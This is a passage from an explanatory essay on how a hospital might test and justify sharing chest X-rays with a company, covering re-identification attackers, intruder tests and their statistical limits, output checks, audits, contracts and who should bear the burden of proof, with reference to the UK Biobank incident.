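| We would tell patients quickly after a breach | A timed rehearsal | A communications plan |
| The commercial terms are public | The contract, including price and resale rights | A statement about public benefit |
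| An outsider has checked all this | A published report by an assessor the hospital doesn't control | An internal review |

### Choosing the attackers

The hospital first has to decide who might try to re-identify patients. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* lists estranged partners, stalkers, journalists and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation, among others. What they already know matters just as much. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* separates details in public registers, such as a date of birth, from those an acquaintance would know, such as medical history and key dates. A neighbour, for example, might know that a patient went to hospital twice, 107 days apart. For scans, the hospital also has to state which images labelled with patients' names an attacker might already have.

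The risk of re-identification also depends on how many possible matches an attacker can check. In *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013) modelled one attacker who checks a single possible match and another who checks them all. On the assumptions used earlier, about 50 women in the hospital's release would share Joan's age and have a pacemaker. An attacker who can check all 50 will find her, while one who checks only one has a 2% chance, well under the 9% limit that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada set for clinical trial data.

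A hospital can leave some people off its list of possible attackers if it gives reasons. In an example from the EDPB, a research institute decides that patients' friends and relatives are extremely unlikely to receive its well-protected table, even after a leak. A hospital couldn't use that reasoning for a file on a public website.

Patients' behaviour also affects the risk of re-identification. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* cites a model in which this risk depends partly on whether people disclose that they are in a dataset. UK Biobank advises its volunteers to be careful about what they post online. Hospital patients can follow such advice only if someone has told them their scans are in a collection.

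### What a failed attack proves

Data holders seldom publish the results of attacks on their own releases. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that a drug company commissioned. Privacy Analytics had anonymised a report on a trial of eye drops for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. A separate firm, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 American patients, using sources such as death records, social media and freedom of information requests.

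Good Research found six suspected matches and had low confidence in all of them. Nobody checked whether any were correct, because the drug company didn't have the patients' names. In earlier studies, about 23% of suspected matches proved correct. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct, and Branson and colleagues consider that rate an upper limit.

Each suspected match took 24.2 hours. If that figure includes the time spent on failures, the whole attack took about 145 hours, or 17 minutes per patient. Someone with a grudge might spend far longer on one person. Relatives and neighbours also have an advantage over hired strangers. In one of the earlier studies on statistical tables, 61% of people's claims to have found themselves or a family member were correct, as were 36% of claims about neighbours.

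Now suppose testers pick 1,000 of the hospital's 120,000 patients at random, try to identify each one, and fail every time. If a fraction *p* of all patients could be identified this way, the chance of 1,000 failures would be

(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.3%, or about 360 patients. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from a few hundred. The limit also depends on how the testers worked:

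| Test, with no successes | 95% upper limit | Patients, of 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients, one attempt each | 0.3% | 360 |
| 10,000 patients, one attempt each | 0.03% | 36 |
| 200 patients, five similar X-rays each | 1.5% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 patients, with an attack that misses half of those it should find | 0.6% | 720 |

The third row counts a patient's five attempts as one, on the assumption that they succeed or fail together. The hospital can find the miss rate in the last row by planting test patients it knows are identifiable and counting how many the testers miss.

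A random sample is also a poor way to check small groups. If 600 of the 120,000 patients have a rare disease, the sample will include about five of them. Even if every attempt to re-identify those five fails, the true re-identification rate in that group could still be as high as 45%, or 270 people. The hospital should test all 600 separately.

These limits apply only to the attack that the testers tried, so no number of failed attempts proves that everyone is safe. For example, a thousand failed web searches don't show whether an insurer with a named X-ray could use it to identify a patient's scan. According to AnoMed's *Strategies to manage the risk of re-identification*, no objective method exists for assessing anonymity, though trying attacks can show that re-identification is possible.

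### Testing the system and the promises

The hospital can test its output check in a similar way. A tester logs in as an ordinary user and tries to take out invented patient records, for example by renaming a table as "results", saving it as a picture or hiding it in a model's numbers. If staff block all 60 varied attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a dishonest user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a file out, unless staff notice the failed attempts.

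The hospital can test whether the staff on duty would notice improper access by having someone borrow a colleague's account and look up an invented patient without warning the staff. It then measures how many hours pass before anyone reacts. UK Biobank learned of its listings from an anonymous email, so it would presumably have failed this test.

Deletion is harder to test because the copies are on other people's computers. About 200 institutions have exemptions that let them hold UK Biobank data. If auditors visited 30 of them at random after the exemptions ended and found no leftover copies, as many as 17 of the 200 could still have one. UK Biobank plans to concentrate its audits where the risk is greatest, which should uncover more problems per visit. But only a random sample can show how common the problem is, so doing both kinds of audit would help.

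Objections are easier to check, because the hospital can verify every one. If it started with 127,000 patients and 5.7% of them had opted out, about 7,200 people should be missing from the release. Staff can use the list of codes to confirm that none of them are in the final files. This check would have caught the failure in care.data, where patients registered objections that nobody applied. The hospital also has to say which objections it honours, since England's national opt-out generally doesn't cover anonymous data.

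A rehearsal can show how fast the hospital would reach patients after a breach. UK Biobank's email system could in theory send 340,000 messages a day, but nobody had tested it at that scale. Volunteers who first heard the news from the media were the most upset, and the tone of their replies improved after UK Biobank wrote to them directly. A hospital that deletes its list of codes should still keep a separate list of whose scans it released, so that it knows whom to tell.

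### The contract and the assessor

Patients can't judge a commercial arrangement if they don't know what the company gets. The hospital should publish the price, who will own the resulting model, whether the company has exclusive use, and what happens to the scans if another firm buys the company. UK Biobank publishes its standard contract with researchers, but medConfidential points out that its agreement with the NHS is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether UK Biobank kept its promises to the NHS.

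Inoue and Viberg Johansson are concerned that people give health data for public benefit and then see it move, without explanation, to organisations with other incentives. They don't object to companies using the data. Publishing the contract provides part of the missing explanation, but it can't show whether the company keeps to the terms.

The ICO lets a data holder run its own intruder test, hire an outsider or combine the two. It says outsiders may know of techniques or data that the holder has overlooked. An outside test may still be only partly independent, however. Good Research had no part in anonymising the trial report and told the sponsor only the summary results. But people from Privacy Analytics and from Novartis, whose group included the trial's sponsor, co-wrote the published paper. A hospital could reduce this conflict of interest by letting a funder choose the assessor and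 by agreeing beforehand to publish the result, whatever it is.

### Download, secure environment or model

The same X-rays can be acceptable to share by one route and not by another. Here are some invented results for the hospital's collection:

| Route | Most important test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Search the release using patients' earlier X-rays | Right patient first for 32,000 of 40,000 | Don't publish |
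| Secure data environment | Try to export test records | 60 of 60 attempts blocked | Admit the company and keep testing |
| Model alone | Membership inference, scored for each patient | 12 of 120,000 patients highly exposed | Depends on what membership reveals |

For the download, the hospital has older X-rays of 40,000 of the patients and uses them as a real attacker would. A success rate of 80% is lower than the rates published matching software achieved on several collections. Few people today have a named X-ray of anyone, but the ICO warns that it is almost impossible to retract public data if people later turn out to be identifiable. The hospital could publish fewer details with each X-ray, so that a successful match reveals less, and then run the tests again.

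In a secure data environment, the company's engineers can't import a named X-ray without permission, so the same 32,000 matches pose much less of a threat. The hospital can accept scans that fail the matching test, as long as its controls on imports, exports and staff access pass their own tests.

If the hospital releases only the trained model, nobody outside has copies of the scans to delete. But testing every patient's exposure is expensive because it requires training many models. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 for each dataset. Testing a smaller version of the company's model would be cheaper, but it could underestimate the exposure, since they found that larger models tended to expose more people. Here, learning that the 12 patients were in the training data would reveal only that they had had a chest X-ray at this hospital, so the hospital might accept the risk. If everyone in the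 training data had lung cancer, it would also reveal their diagnosis, and the hospital should keep the model on its own computers.

### What existing documents leave untested

Data holders already produce documents that are supposed to give assurance:

| Document | What it can show | What it usually leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Recipients, purposes and the risks the holder has thought of | Whether the description is true and the controls work |
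| Expert determination | Estimated risk from expected recipients | Exports, deletion, objections and later misuse |
| Accreditation | Whether an environment's staff and systems meet a standard | The risk in this collection or this model |
| Public register | Approved users and their stated purposes | What they actually do, and who borrows their accounts |
| Annual declaration | What the recipient says about its own conduct | Whether that is true |

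An impact assessment can be wrong about who has access to records. In the Palantir case, NHS England wrongly stated in its assessment that only its own staff could see identifiable records. An assessor with a list of active accounts could have found the mistake quickly.

Expert assessments vary in rigour. Branson and colleagues reported in 2020 that 61% of the trial dossiers published under the European Medicines Agency's policy used ratings such as low, medium or high risk, based on methods each company devised itself. Only 10% estimated a probability. Other people can recalculate a probability, though it isn't always better than a rating because it depends on which attackers the expert assumed.

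Jefferson and Smith (2026) argue in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that secure environments for health data should be accredited. The UK has about 100 of these environments and no mandatory standard, so similar data can be protected very differently in different places. Scotland already accredits its own, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits environments for non-health data. Jefferson and Smith also recommend SATRE, a standard design for such environments that came out of DARE UK. Jefferson directs DARE UK, which gives her an interest in that design but no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap in standards.

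An accreditor would have to test controls instead of accepting a claim to follow a framework. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but it described "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications. medConfidential notes that the official definition requires someone to screen and approve outputs. UK Biobank's version did nothing to stop a user from exporting a table.

UK Biobank also published a summary of every approved project in a public register and required each institution to confirm once a year that everyone with access was registered. It called these declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but annual declarations can't provide real-time oversight. Two of the exports involved people who weren't registered.

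### Oversight after access is granted

Most of these documents describe an arrangement at one moment. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that this is the main weakness of health data governance, which focuses mostly on deciding who gets access. They want the holder's duties to continue for as long as anyone uses the data. The UK Biobank exports happened after approval, so a better application form alone could not have prevented them.

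Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 200 chance per year of lending their account to someone else. With 50 users over three years, the chance that at least one of them does so is 53%, even if a committee has vetted them all carefully.

The risk of re-identification also changes over time. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released annual statistics about a programme for three years but refused in the fourth, because the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a reason to identify them, and the press had published more about them. A hospital that adds new X-rays each year should likewise repeat its tests with each addition, and after a leak of named scans elsewhere or the release of better matching software. The EDPB recommends building in a safety margin, so that a modest improvement in attackers' abilities doesn't immediately make the data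 identifiable.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson propose that data holders keep the power to demand reports, inspect logs, control outputs and suspend access during an investigation. Funders and regulators would require a plan for overseeing later use, and the public could see who was using the data and why. Output checks are more useful than logs and reports, which mostly help after something has gone wrong, because they can stop an export before it happens.

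Their argument for continuous oversight also affects the choice between giving developers accounts and letting them download scans. A hospital can suspend an account within minutes but has little power over a downloaded copy, so anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to oppose open downloads of sensitive scans, even if the first round of tests goes well.

### What strict controls cost

Controls take staff and time. UK Biobank estimates that checking outputs manually would take more than 80 full-time staff, which would come to more than £4 million a year if each cost £50,000. A hospital with one project would need far fewer, but it has less money and may not employ anyone who can test an image model by attacking it. Inoue and Viberg Johansson warn that the resources for secure systems vary widely between institutions and countries. If only rich hospitals can meet the standard, developers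 will train models on scans from those hospitals' patients, and the models may work less well elsewhere.

Slow controls can reduce security, because researchers who can't get their work done in the approved system may keep local copies or send files informally, where nobody logs what happens. Inoue and Viberg Johansson therefore want light checks for routine, low-risk work and stricter ones for uses such as model training or highly identifiable linkage. They also oppose blanket rules that keep data inside one country.

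Easy access has produced much research. UK Biobank let more than 4,000 projects download data between 2012 and mid-2024. It knows of no re-identification without a volunteer's help, though it might not hear of one. Sharing also lets several teams train or test models on one hospital's scans without any patient needing another dose of radiation.

Delay can also harm patients. If the company's software would find 40 lung cancers a year that radiologists miss, six more months of testing would delay diagnosis for about 20 people. The 360 patients are the most that a particular attack could identify. If there is a 1% chance that anyone carries it out, the expected number identified is at most about four. A supporter of early release could reasonably conclude that the extra tests do more harm than good.

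This argument relies on two guesses, the 40 cancers and the 1%, and the company gains if people accept optimistic figures for both. The hospital should ask for evidence of the benefit as well, such as the software's results on scans from other hospitals.

Restricting data too much may do the most harm to patients with rare diseases. Suppose 60 patients in the collection have one such disease, and the hospital removes 40 of them because their records are too distinctive. The company then has fewer examples to train and test its model on. If the model detects 80% of cases among 60 test patients, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 20 test patients, it is about 18 points, so the model's failures on these patients could go unnoticed.

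### Who should have to prove what

A cautious approach would require the hospital and the company to support every claim before release, because they have the data, can pay for the tests and expect to benefit, while patients can't see what happens to their scans. Applied strictly, this would stop all sharing, because nobody can prove that no attack will ever work.

Outsiders rarely have the evidence to show that releasing scans is too risky. Before April 2026, a volunteer could not have run a test to show that UK Biobank's users could export protected tables, and victims of undetected misuse don't know to complain. This is a problem for the opposite view, that anyone who wants to withhold scans should have to describe a realistic attacker and show that the likely harm exceeds the loss to research. Such a requirement would, however, prevent vague fears from blocking useful work.

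The better rule is to assign the burden of proof according to whether the hospital can reverse its decision. Before offering scans as an open download, which it can't reverse, the hospital should have to support every claim that applies. For a secure data environment, it should have to show in live tests that its controls work. After that, it is fair to ask objectors to point to a specific weakness, as long as the hospital publishes enough information for them to find one. If a model will leave the hospital's control, its developer should have to show that it doesn't expose patients, because the developer knows best how it was built.

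Removing patients from a collection also needs justification. Anyone who proposes leaving out people with a rare disease should estimate how much worse the model will be at diagnosing it. The ICO suggests consulting patient groups about the likely consequences of identification. The hospital could also ask these groups whether their members would rather accept a higher risk of identification or a model that has learned little about their disease.
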